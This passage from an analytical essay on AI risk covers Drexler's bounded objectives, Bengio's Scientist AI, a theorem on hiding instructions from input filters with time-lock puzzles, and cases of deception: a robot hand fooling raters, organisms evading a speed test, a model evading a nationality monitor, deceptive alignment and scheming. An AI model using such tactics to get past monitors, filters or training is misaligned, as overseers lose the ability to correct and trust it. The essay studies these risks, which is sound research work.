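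This attack is not practical. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters for how security grows with the size of the problem. For a problem of size n, the attack takes roughly n raised to a multiple of log n steps. If the multiple is 1 and logarithms are base 2, that comes to 2^64 steps for n = 256 and 2^100 for n = 1,024. An attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^1,024. Making n larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

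The current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and gain security in another way. Against them, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. It would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) cites an MIT cryptographer who said the attack would take quantum computers "larger than the Earth". CIRG expects others to improve the attack and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to the new encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics. It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that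 some of the other results strengthen the case for relying on them.

The lattice work doesn't support the narrow-search claim either, because a general model did it. It does show that people can direct a system with a broad world model at a narrow problem and get a result that could matter to almost everyone, without the system pursuing any strategy beyond solving the problem. Anthropic warned cryptographers before publishing, but a less careful developer with a practical attack of this kind could have caused enormous harm.

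### Drexler on optimization as a constraint

Drexler argues that stronger optimization can make a system safer. Optimizing a design for one purpose removes abilities that the purpose doesn't need, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. He expects the same of AI systems if their objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and if it penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people. With a bounded objective, distant consequences add nothing to the score, so the system isn't optimizing for them. If the objective also penalizes side effects, stronger optimization will reduce them. And if it penalizes computing heavily enough, stronger optimization will remove the spare planning ability that a system would need to come up with a perverse plan.

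He applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which he thinks covers only goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system whose goal ends with the current sentence would waste resources by trying to preserve itself or acquire more computers.

A narrow subject doesn't make an objective bounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Suppose x units of computing give a chess program a 1 − 1/(1 + x) chance of winning. If computing is free, more is always better. If each unit costs c, the program does best when

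1 − 1/(1 + x) − cx

is as large as possible, which happens when x = 1/√c − 1. At a cost of 0.01 per unit, the best choice is 9 units and a 90% chance of winning. A stronger optimizer gets closer to 9 units, and has no reason to go beyond it. At a cost of 0.0001, the best choice is 99 units. The objective determines how much the program takes, and the strength of the optimization determines how exactly it takes that amount.

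Most of the examples above violate at least one of Drexler's conditions.

| Example | Bounded objective? | Pays for resources? | Pays for side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved noughts-and-crosses player | Yes, winning matches | Not for its opponents' memory | No |
| Pathogen | No, reproduction has no end point | Only for its own | Only if harming the host slows its spread |
| BoMAI | Yes, one episode | No | No |
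| Selling program in 2010 | Yes, 75,000 contracts | No | No, it ignored the price |
| Molecule generator | Usually, a list of candidates | Sometimes, for computing | Only for harms included in its score |

The evolved player is the most awkward case for Drexler, because its objective was about as bounded as an objective can be. Crashing the opponent helped it win, so optimization for the task strengthened that behavior. Drexler's bounds remove the incentive to cause effects that are irrelevant to the task, but only the costs discourage harmful effects that help with it, and those costs have to cover the right things. When researchers on one GenProg project limited programs' processor time, evolution produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

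The lattice work differs from Drexler's picture in another way, because Anthropic used a general model instead of optimizing a system for lattices and stripping out everything else. Drexler's argument applies to a developer who removes abilities a task doesn't need, but a company that sells one model for thousands of uses has a commercial reason to keep them.

Drexler doesn't claim that his conditions always hold. He describes a system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. He points out that it could profit from a bet on falling prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Telling it to stop trading at five o'clock would bound its objective in time, but it could still profit by crashing the grid at four.

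## Broad knowledge without strong search

A trading system that crashes a power grid to profit from falling prices needs information about how a blackout affects markets. One way to prevent this is to keep that information out of the system. Drexler accepts this option, but his translation example suggests that it isn't always necessary, because a narrow task can constrain a system with broad knowledge.

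Developers define a translation system's task through the sentence pairs they train it on, the way they score it and the computing time they allow it. They don't need a formal definition of translation to keep it on task. Drexler expects many other tasks to work like this, from driving a car to engineering a city's transport, though he leaves open how many. City transport looks harder than translation, because a plan can score well on travel times and still destroy a neighborhood.

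Small changes to a system's objective can matter more than what it knows. Drexler distinguishes advice optimized to produce a result from advice optimized to produce a result if the client follows it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client who follows it. The client follows it half the time if the system describes it accurately, and 90% of the time if the system exaggerates. A system scored on actual results averages 5 if it is accurate and 9 if it exaggerates, so it exaggerates. A system scored on what happens if the client follows the plan gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Both systems could have the same knowledge and search equally hard. Drexler warns, though, that competition may favor whichever system clients find most appealing.

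### The three pillars of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base a research plan on this separation of knowledge from goals. They describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make with them, roughly its action space and reach combined. Intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to reason from it. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

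A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralyzed, may be brilliant and determined but has hardly any affordances, or ways to act on the world. A self-driving car has goals and affordances, but its intelligence is narrow. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might be safe enough to use, though they worry that several of them could collude. Their main proposal is an AI that keeps broad knowledge but lacks goal-directedness.

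Bengio and colleagues use "preference" to mean a choice that the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a scan shows a tumor, and 30% of scans of a certain kind do. Under the usual scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities, the program does best by answering 0.3. If its designers count tumor cases double, the best answer becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. Because this answer depends on the designers' choice of weight as well as the data, Bengio and colleagues would say that only the second program has a preference, even if that preference is sensible.

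Scientist AI is a proposed system with two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, given all the theories. Ideally, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. It also starts afresh with every question, so it has no memory in which to keep a plan.

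Scientist AI would also differ from a language model in how it treats text. Language models learn what people write, including many false things. Scientist AI would take a sentence in its data as proof only that somebody wrote it. If a company's website calls its product harmless, the system could be almost certain that the company published the claim and still give the claim a low probability.

Scientist AI would still need strong search, because finding good theories among an enormous number of candidates is an optimization problem, as Bengio and colleagues say of reasoning and learning in general. It would therefore have both a broad world model and strong optimization. If the plan works, it still wouldn't pursue a catastrophic strategy, because it selects theories for accuracy and doesn't select outputs for their effects. This is consistent with the joint claim, which is only that both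 ingredients are necessary. But "strong optimization" in that claim then has to mean selecting actions by their consequences.

However, accuracy doesn't always determine a single forecast. Suppose a system publishes forecasts about a bank. If it announces a 5% chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%, but if it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so something other than accuracy determines which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing it would do harm. They also train the system on a fixed dataset, so that it can improve its score only by changing its own parameters. Scoring it on long-run accuracy in the real world would reward it for making the world more predictable.

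Bengio and colleagues also argue that Scientist AI is less likely to have a hidden agenda because it gives longer theories less starting weight, much as BoMAI penalizes models that use more memory. A theory that needed extra length to include a secret goal would begin at a disadvantage. A real system would have to approximate this ideal with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues admit that training may miss good theories. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, predicts that the design would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The post also raises a philosophical difficulty with the idea that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself, which is a fair worry if the AI becomes an important part of that world.

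LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio leads work on the plan, holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how it unfolds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents LawZero's formal case, which concerns a system trained to approximate the probabilities that its data support. It argues that the constraints that make such a predictor accurate also make coordinated deception harder. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the approach addresses the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimize for outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. The guarantees cover goals that arise inside the predictor, but they don't stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

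### When people supply the planning

Turning a predictor into an agent may take very little work, and Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do it, even by accident. A program queries the predictor, Scientist AI, about what an agent would do next to reach some goal. Other software carries out the answer, and the program includes the result in its next query. The predictor still doesn't choose its answers for their effects, but if it accurately predicts a skilled strategist's next move, the software makes that move.

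People can also do the planning. Carlsmith's account requires the AI to plan and to understand power, but intelligence agencies and criminal gangs already do both. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and designed the attack for Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The software itself did not model the reasons for stopping Iran from enriching uranium. An AI system with expert knowledge of hacking, persuasion and logistics could help such groups in many fields at once, and copying it would cost almost nothing.

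An adviser that knows more also leaves its user less searching to do. If better knowledge raises the share of its plans that would work from one in a million to one in a thousand, a user who can judge a plan in ten minutes needs about four weeks of full-time work to find a working one, instead of more than 80 years. This is probably the best argument for the claim that breadth alone is enough, though somebody still has to do about 10 bits of selection. The user also has to tell which plans would work, which is hard if nobody has tried anything like them.

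One could defend the joint claim by counting the person as part of the system, since the person and the AI together have broad knowledge and the ability to plan. The claim would then be less useful to developers, because users could supply the planning that a developer had kept out of the AI.

Even so, a person with a powerful tool poses a different problem from an autonomous agent. Human plots involve messages, payments and accomplices that police can look for, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems at once. Laws and access controls are also designed for people. But human plots require less of the AI, so they could become dangerous sooner.

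### Filtering requests and answers

If the danger comes from users, a natural safeguard is a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter of this kind works for every model.

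The main theorem lets the filter's designers query the model as often as they like, but the filter can't use the model's internal workings and must run much faster than the model. It must also let through nearly all prompts from an innocent source that produces many different harmless ones. For any such source, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts that the filter can't tell apart from the innocent ones.

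The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One way to make a puzzle is to start with the number 2 and square it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by some number N. As far as anyone knows, there is no shortcut unless you know the prime factors of N. For example, if N = 7 × 11 = 77, ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 1,024. The successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, ending at 16. Someone who knows the factors can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and get the same answer from 2^4 = 16. With large primes and billions of squarings, the maker still gets the answer almost at once, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The maker can use the answer as a key to scramble a message.

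The sender then hides the puzzle in ordinary word choices. If an innocent prompt is equally likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello", that choice can carry one bit, and a long enough prompt can carry the whole puzzle. The prompt looks innocent to any filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle, but the model has enough time to solve it, recover the instruction and follow it.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to much slower filters, which also fail if the model and the user share a secret key, or if the user has a public key belonging to the model. For filters that check answers, they prove that every model has a counterpart whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, but which are harmful by a standard that the filter can't consult. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain customers. Rewording prompts isn't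 a reliable defense either. Some proposed watermarks for AI text hide a pattern in word choices, and if such a pattern can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can too.

These theorems show that some models defeat filters, but not that any ordinary model does. The model must be able to decode the hidden instruction, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived. They argue, however, that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum smart contract. They conclude that an AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, meaning that an external filter can't guarantee safety. This conclusion is an interpretation of the theorems, and it applies more strongly to a model that nobody can inspect than to one whose developers control its training.

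Ball and colleagues argue in part against Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues want to use as a guardrail that blocks an agent's risky actions. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, so Ball and colleagues ask why we shouldn't use the trustworthy system and drop the agent. One possible answer is that checking a plan can be easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it, so a guardrail might use far less computation on each plan than the agent used to devise it. That answer fails when the harm in a plan is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues add that sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is may be to carry it out, and a system that only predicts can't take that step.

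### Whether breadth brings search with it

All of this assumes that a model can gain broad knowledge without learning much about planning, which may be false. In the 2023 essay that placed AlphaGo and the stock trader on two axes, Steinhardt argued that training a model only to predict the next word would still teach it to plan. People usually write with a plan in mind, if only about how to finish the sentence. They also write histories and novels about people who pursue plans for years. A model that can work out what a swindler needs to do next will be better at predicting what the swindler writes in his next letter.

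Steinhardt did not conclude that such a model would pursue plans of its own, since its training rewards it only for predicting the next word. But he saw several ways its ability to plan could come to serve longer-term goals. Developers can lengthen the training horizon by rewarding whole replies instead of single words, or train the model on reasoning that they kept because it reached the right answer. A prompt can also bring out a persona that has goals. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, tried to convince a user that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was malfunctioning. Steinhardt's argument makes it likely that broad training on human writing produces some ability to plan, but we can't infer from it what a given model will use that ability for.

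Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the variety of situations a system faces. In their toy model, a system that meets many kinds of situation gains more from searching while it runs. They also argue that search is a compact way to store complicated behavior. Memorizing a path through a maze with 1,000 left-or-right turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general method for solving mazes can be shorter and works on every maze. If training favors simple solutions, it might produce a maze solver even when it uses only one maze. They also suspect that a system that predicts people has to represent how people pursue goals, and could reuse that machinery to pursue its own goals.

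Other pressures work against search. Searching takes time while the system runs, so training that penalizes slow answers favors learned heuristics. Training also improves a network in small steps and might never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions under which systems learn to search are poorly understood. They suggest that building many systems for restricted tasks, as Drexler proposes, could make learned search less likely. It is hard to decide what counts as restricted, though. Translation, for example, is one task, but nearly every sentence is new.

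The theorem in *General agents contain world models* runs in the other direction, from competence to knowledge, and it limits how inaccurate that knowledge can be. It covers agents that can achieve goals made up of as many as n steps. An agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so δ = 0 means that it does as well as possible. If an action leads to some result with probability P, an observer can work out P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

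√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent with n = 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1, and an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could does the same with n = 501. Agents that can complete long tasks even occasionally must therefore have learned a lot about their surroundings. They may still have no useful idea of how likely a rare event is. For P = 0.001 and a perfect agent with n = 51, the error bound is about 0.006, six times the probability.

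In an experiment with a simulated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover a good model of the environment from the agents' choices, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* assumes only that the agent is competent at goals that offer a choice between two alternatives.

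The breadth-alone claim would need the reverse, that knowledge brings competence at pursuing goals. It doesn't always, since an encyclopedia contains broad knowledge but can't pursue goals. But according to the paper that proves the theorem, an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined objective, without further practice. A short program could do this for the simulated environment by using the model to predict the results of every sequence of 10 actions. That takes 5^10, or about 9.8 million, predictions, which is easy for a computer. In a more complicated world, the number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable, and the program needs good guesses about which ones to try, which a broad model may also be able to provide.

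In his 2019 report, Drexler imagined specialized systems that each provide a particular service. In 2023, after capable language models had arrived, he thought much of this picture still held. One general model could do many focused jobs, and intelligence had emerged without goals. But depending on the prompt, the same models could readily play the part of an AI that pursues a limited goal or one that proposes a plan for world conquest. He called this far from reassuring and thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He expected the main threat to come from people misusing AI through malice, ambition or carelessness. He still saw no good reason to build a single powerful agent when a group of specialized ones could do the same work. A reader replied that someone who wants more money would have a strong reason to want one agent that earns it unsupervised.

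### Whether broad knowledge protects

Broad knowledge could also make a strong optimizer safer, because it would include knowledge of what people object to. In an example Thorstad takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people tell a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave this goal to GPT-4o, then already an older model, and asked whether it would consider giving people tumors. It answered no, because its aim would be to reduce suffering. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploiting badly worded goals.

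Thorstad makes a similar point about the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. It was a simple system trained on one game. Any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. He expects unintended goals to become rarer and less extreme as systems train on a wider range of situations, as he thinks happens with people.

The usual reply is that a system can understand what its developers want without caring about it. Hubinger and colleagues compare AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Many people now understand this and still choose not to have children. Similarly, a system could predict exactly what its developers would object to and give those objections no weight.

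Thorstad's examples and this reply are about different failures. Russell's AI takes a badly worded instruction literally, and language models are good evidence that AI systems don't have to do that. The reply concerns a system that training has already given the wrong objective. Asking a chatbot about tumors doesn't test for a wrong objective, because a system that has one could still know the right answer. Its knowledge of what people want protects them only if that knowledge affects which actions it selects.

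Drexler proposes that developers train a model to predict human approval from news, fiction, court records and other accounts of how people react to one another, and use it to check an agent's plans. The model would reject a plan that gave everyone tumors, but it would miss side effects that nobody had predicted, since it evaluates only the consequences that a plan describes.

Such a check is more likely to fail when the agent has strong search. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI's planning power could magnify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. Suppose the approval model wrongly accepts one harmful plan in every 10,000 candidates, and that such plans always score higher than safe ones. An agent that compares 10 candidates will choose a harmful plan about 0.1% of the time, and one that compares 10,000 will do so 63% of the time. If broader knowledge cut the approval model's errors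 to one in a million, the agent comparing 10,000 candidates would choose a harmful plan only about 1% of the time, but an agent comparing a million would still do so 63% of the time.

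## What a system needs in order to deceive its overseers

An approval model can wrongly accept one harmful plan in a million by accident, but an agent can also cause such mistakes by changing what its overseers see or believe. How much knowledge and search this takes depends on what counts as deception.

In his 2023 essay, Steinhardt defined deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor instead of doing the intended task, because this earns as much reward or more. His definition doesn't require intent, so training alone can select for the behavior. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, similarly counts any behavior that creates false beliefs and benefits the system, whatever goes on inside it. Deception in this sense can be called rewarded deception. In strategic deception, by contrast, the running system picks a misleading action because of what it expects the overseer to believe as a result,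 which requires some representation of the overseer's beliefs.

### Deception without a model of the person deceived

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to the task. A neural network called a reward predictor learned to score clips the way people would, and the training process then reinforced whatever behavior scored highest. If one clip's total score is one point higher than another's, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

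OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters were judging depth from flat video, and each time they preferred such a clip, they reinforced the movement. This did not require the robot to represent the raters or their beliefs. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

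*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes digital organisms that evolved to evade a test meant to remove faster-copying mutants. The organisms were programs that copied themselves, and they ran and copied faster if they performed certain tasks. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations while keeping them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had used the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves in response.

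Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks at random, only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

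The random strategy did not require the organisms to recognize the test. It still counts as rewarded deception, since evolution kept the randomness because it got organisms past the test. By contrast, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but nothing favors hiding because of its effect on anyone.

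Rewarded deception therefore doesn't require a broad world model. The robot hand and the organisms are fair evidence that narrow search can produce deception, but weaker evidence that it can cause a catastrophe, because people noticed both problems and had time to fix them, as in the earlier examples from digital evolution.

### Deception aimed at a belief

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a classification of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's shape fools predators, and the insect cannot stop being deceptive. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog might whine at the door to get into the garden because whining has worked before, without knowing that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.

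Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus mainly on detecting deception like the poker player's. They think that developers can often measure and train away simpler kinds, such as flattery, but that a system that models its overseers might undermine those methods.

It's hard to tell a habit from a bluff by watching a single case. One test is to change what the target believes and see whether the behavior changes. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, habit is the likelier explanation. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model trained to summarize loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this,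 or training might have taught it to use harsher words for some applicants. Smith and colleagues would guess the latter because the task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

Another test is whether a system prefers falsehoods only when they help. Suppose a trading system would lose its profits if it admitted to insider trading. Denying a trade it made protects the profits, but admitting to a trade it never made gains nothing. A system that favors both falsehoods may just be unreliable. If it favors only the profitable one, Shkolnikov would take this as evidence that the benefit of misleading someone affects its choice.

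Strategic deception doesn't always require a broad world model either. Suppose a poker program with a worthless hand can bet 50 to win a pot of 100. If its opponent folds with probability p, the bluff gains 100p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is more than a third. The program needs little information about its opponent beyond how likely a fold is after each kind of bet. If it also stopped bluffing once its opponent had seen its cards, it would pass the test that the whining dog fails, although one could argue that it predicts behavior without representing a belief.

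Overseers of an AI system may read logs, rerun tests, ask colleagues, or notice that money is missing. To mislead them for long, the system would have to predict what they would find in each case, so it needs a broader world model when they have more independent ways to check.

### When controlling an overseer's beliefs helps

A test from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, shows when a system could gain by influencing a particular variable, such as an overseer's belief. It uses causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and mark some points as decisions and others as parts of the objective. For the robot hand, the arrows run as follows:

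movement → video → rater's belief → rating

Let U be the value of the objective and let X be the variable in question. Write X_d for the value that X would have had if the system had made decision d. The system has an incentive to control X if, for every best policy and given what the system has observed, some decision d makes

E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U]

Here E is the average over whatever remains uncertain. Suppose the rating is 1 if the rater believes the robot has grasped the object, and 0 otherwise. Blocking the camera earns 1. If the camera stays blocked but the rater has the belief he would have had if the arm had stayed at rest, the rating falls to 0. The same change in belief also lowers the rating to 0 if the robot's best policy was a real grasp, so the robot has an incentive to control the belief in both cases.

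Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path from the decision through X to the objective. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive or indicate how strong one would be. If a rater gave every clip a 1, the robot would have nothing to gain, even though the diagram would have the same arrows.

Designers can sometimes remove the path from the rater's beliefs to the score, for instance by having the simulator measure the object's height and using that as the score. The robot might still block the camera while moving, but the definition doesn't count side effects. Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that recommends posts. If its objective is clicks, it can gain by changing users' opinions, for instance by making them more emotional and so more predictable. It gains nothing by changing their opinions if its objective is instead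 the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of their original preferences.

This is difficult when no instrument can measure what people want. The score for a business plan or research report usually depends on someone's opinion, so the evaluator's beliefs are on the causal path from the system's output to its score. Russell has suggested that an advanced AI would manipulate its overseers to get reward, and Everitt and colleagues see this as the same kind of incentive.

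The test is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. Suppose the robot's score is based on the object's height, but an overseer who thinks the robot is malfunctioning will switch it off. The overseer's belief now affects whether the robot can lift the object tomorrow. If the objective includes tomorrow's lifts, there is again a path through the belief. A shorter horizon that covers only today's lifts removes that path and so removes an incentive to deceive.

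The theorem is about incentives, so the path existed for the robot hand even though it didn't need to represent the rater. A system has to represent at least part of a path to exploit it, unless it first stumbles on a way to do so.

### Deceiving the training process

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that has its own objective but behaves as training requires so that training won't change that objective. In their example, training rewards a robot on a small grid for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The robot is trained for two episodes and then runs for three more in which nobody modifies it. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in the other three.

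The result depends on how much the robot values later episodes. Suppose it values each episode at γ times the one before. Going to B at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 2.2, so the robot waits. At γ = 0.5, waiting is worth about 0.44, so the robot goes straight to B and training corrects it. The two options are equal at about γ = 0.68.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's objective must extend beyond the next time training modifies it. The system must also model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end. If the grid robot thought that all five episodes were training, it would have no reason to wait.

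The last condition concerns what the system expects, so a system with a broad but inaccurate world model may also behave deceptively if it wrongly expects its training to end soon.

The system may also not need to know much. It needs to model the pressure that training puts on it, but not how the training algorithm works. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could learn the effects of updates like any other regularity in its environment. It could also learn about them through its task. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might read news about AI and work out its own situation.

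Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it tries to do well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He lists three requirements. The system must have situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is in training, what training rewards, and roughly how the world works. It must have a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period whose consequences training directly rewards or punishes. It must also conclude that earning reward now will help it gain power to pursue that goal.

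The table sorts these conditions into breadth, search and horizon. Both accounts also assume that the system plans, so even the conditions under breadth and horizon presuppose search.

| Source | Condition | Type | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Objective extends past the next modification | Horizon | The system pursues its own objective at once |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Models the pressure from training | Breadth of world model | It sees no reason to give up anything now |
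| Hubinger and colleagues | Expects the threat of modification to end | Breadth of world model | It sees no benefit in waiting |
| Carlsmith | Situational awareness | Breadth of world model | It doesn't know what training rewards |
| Carlsmith | Goal extends beyond the episode | Horizon | It has no use for power that comes later |
| Carlsmith | Concludes that reward now brings power later | Search | It doesn't connect good performance with power |

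Schemers therefore fit the claim that catastrophic strategies require both broad world models and strong optimization fairly well, though the claim leaves out time horizon. It is uncertain how broad their world models must be. Carlsmith thinks a system could start scheming without knowing which company was training it or what year it was, if it concluded that doing well in training would probably help regardless. He also thinks that coding, and perhaps some research, may not require situational awareness, so a developer could try to keep systems for that work from acquiring it.

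Scheming also requires extra reasoning, because the system has to work out how good performance serves a distant goal and watch for chances to escape while doing the work that training rewards. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make this extra reasoning a greater disadvantage by giving systems less time to think. In 2023 he nevertheless put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% for a model that was somewhat better than humans, pursued coherent goals, understood its situation, and had been trained by the standard methods of the time on long, varied tasks.

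A short horizon doesn't rule out deception. Carlsmith points out that a system that cares only about the current episode may still fake good intentions if people would otherwise shut it down partway through.

### Why deception could appear abruptly

Steinhardt gave a simple example of how the incentive to deceive might change as a system improves. Suppose that people rate its outputs from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive one gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive one that somebody catches gets 1. If p is the chance that nobody notices, deception pays when

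6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6

which means p > 5/5.5, or about 91%. At a 90% success rate, deception earns 5.95 on average and honesty is better. At 92%, it earns 6.06. A system that always took the better option would go from never deceiving to always deceiving after a two-point improvement. The raters would catch only 8% of the deceptive answers, so their records would greatly understate the change.

Steinhardt adds that the change would be smoother in practice, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. Suppose that the odds of success vary from question to question, and that on about two-thirds of questions they are within a factor of 2.7 of the median (a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale). Deception then pays on the following share of questions:

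| Median chance of success | Share of questions on which deception pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 91% | 50% |
| 97% | 88% |
| 99% | 99% |

The change here is gradual but still fast. Raising the median from 75% to 97% increases the share of questions answered deceptively from about one in nine to seven in eight.

The threshold is the honest rating minus the rating for getting caught, divided by the rating for undetected deception minus the rating for getting caught. If honest work on a hard task gets a rating of only 3, the threshold falls to 2/5.5, or 36%, so deception may become worthwhile first on tasks that the system can't do well. A harsher penalty raises the threshold, to about 99% if the rating for getting caught is −50. The system would then deceive less often, but any deception that was still worthwhile would escape notice at least 99% of the time.

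Steinhardt expected several trends to make deception more likely to succeed. With more feedback, a system learns its raters' blind spots, and in longer conversations it can infer one person's politics, fears and wishes. Internet access lets it change the evidence. If ratings favor answers that agree with the rater and cite a source, and the rater is wrong, the best-rated action might be to open fake accounts, post the wrong answer on a forum, and link to it. Feedback and conversations broaden the system's world model, and internet access broadens its action space. The system in this example never needs to compare more than two options, so greater breadth can change its behavior without more search.

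An abrupt change is less likely if the system learns only by trial and error. While raters catch more than one deception in eleven, training penalizes the attempts, and the system may stop making them. It then has no way to discover when deception would start to succeed. A system that can predict its raters' reactions could work this out without trying. Without that ability, deception would more likely grow out of mild forms that raters rarely punish, such as saying that a question has no single right answer when it does, a habit Steinhardt noticed in early chatbots.

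## Experiments that vary breadth or optimization

Steinhardt's threshold for deception comes from invented ratings. To test whether better knowledge or stronger search changes how real systems behave, researchers have to change one, hold the other roughly fixed, and count how often the system misbehaves. Optimization is easier to vary, because researchers can make the same model reason for longer, or test copies of it saved at different points in training, without changing most of what it knows.

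### Longer reasoning in the same model

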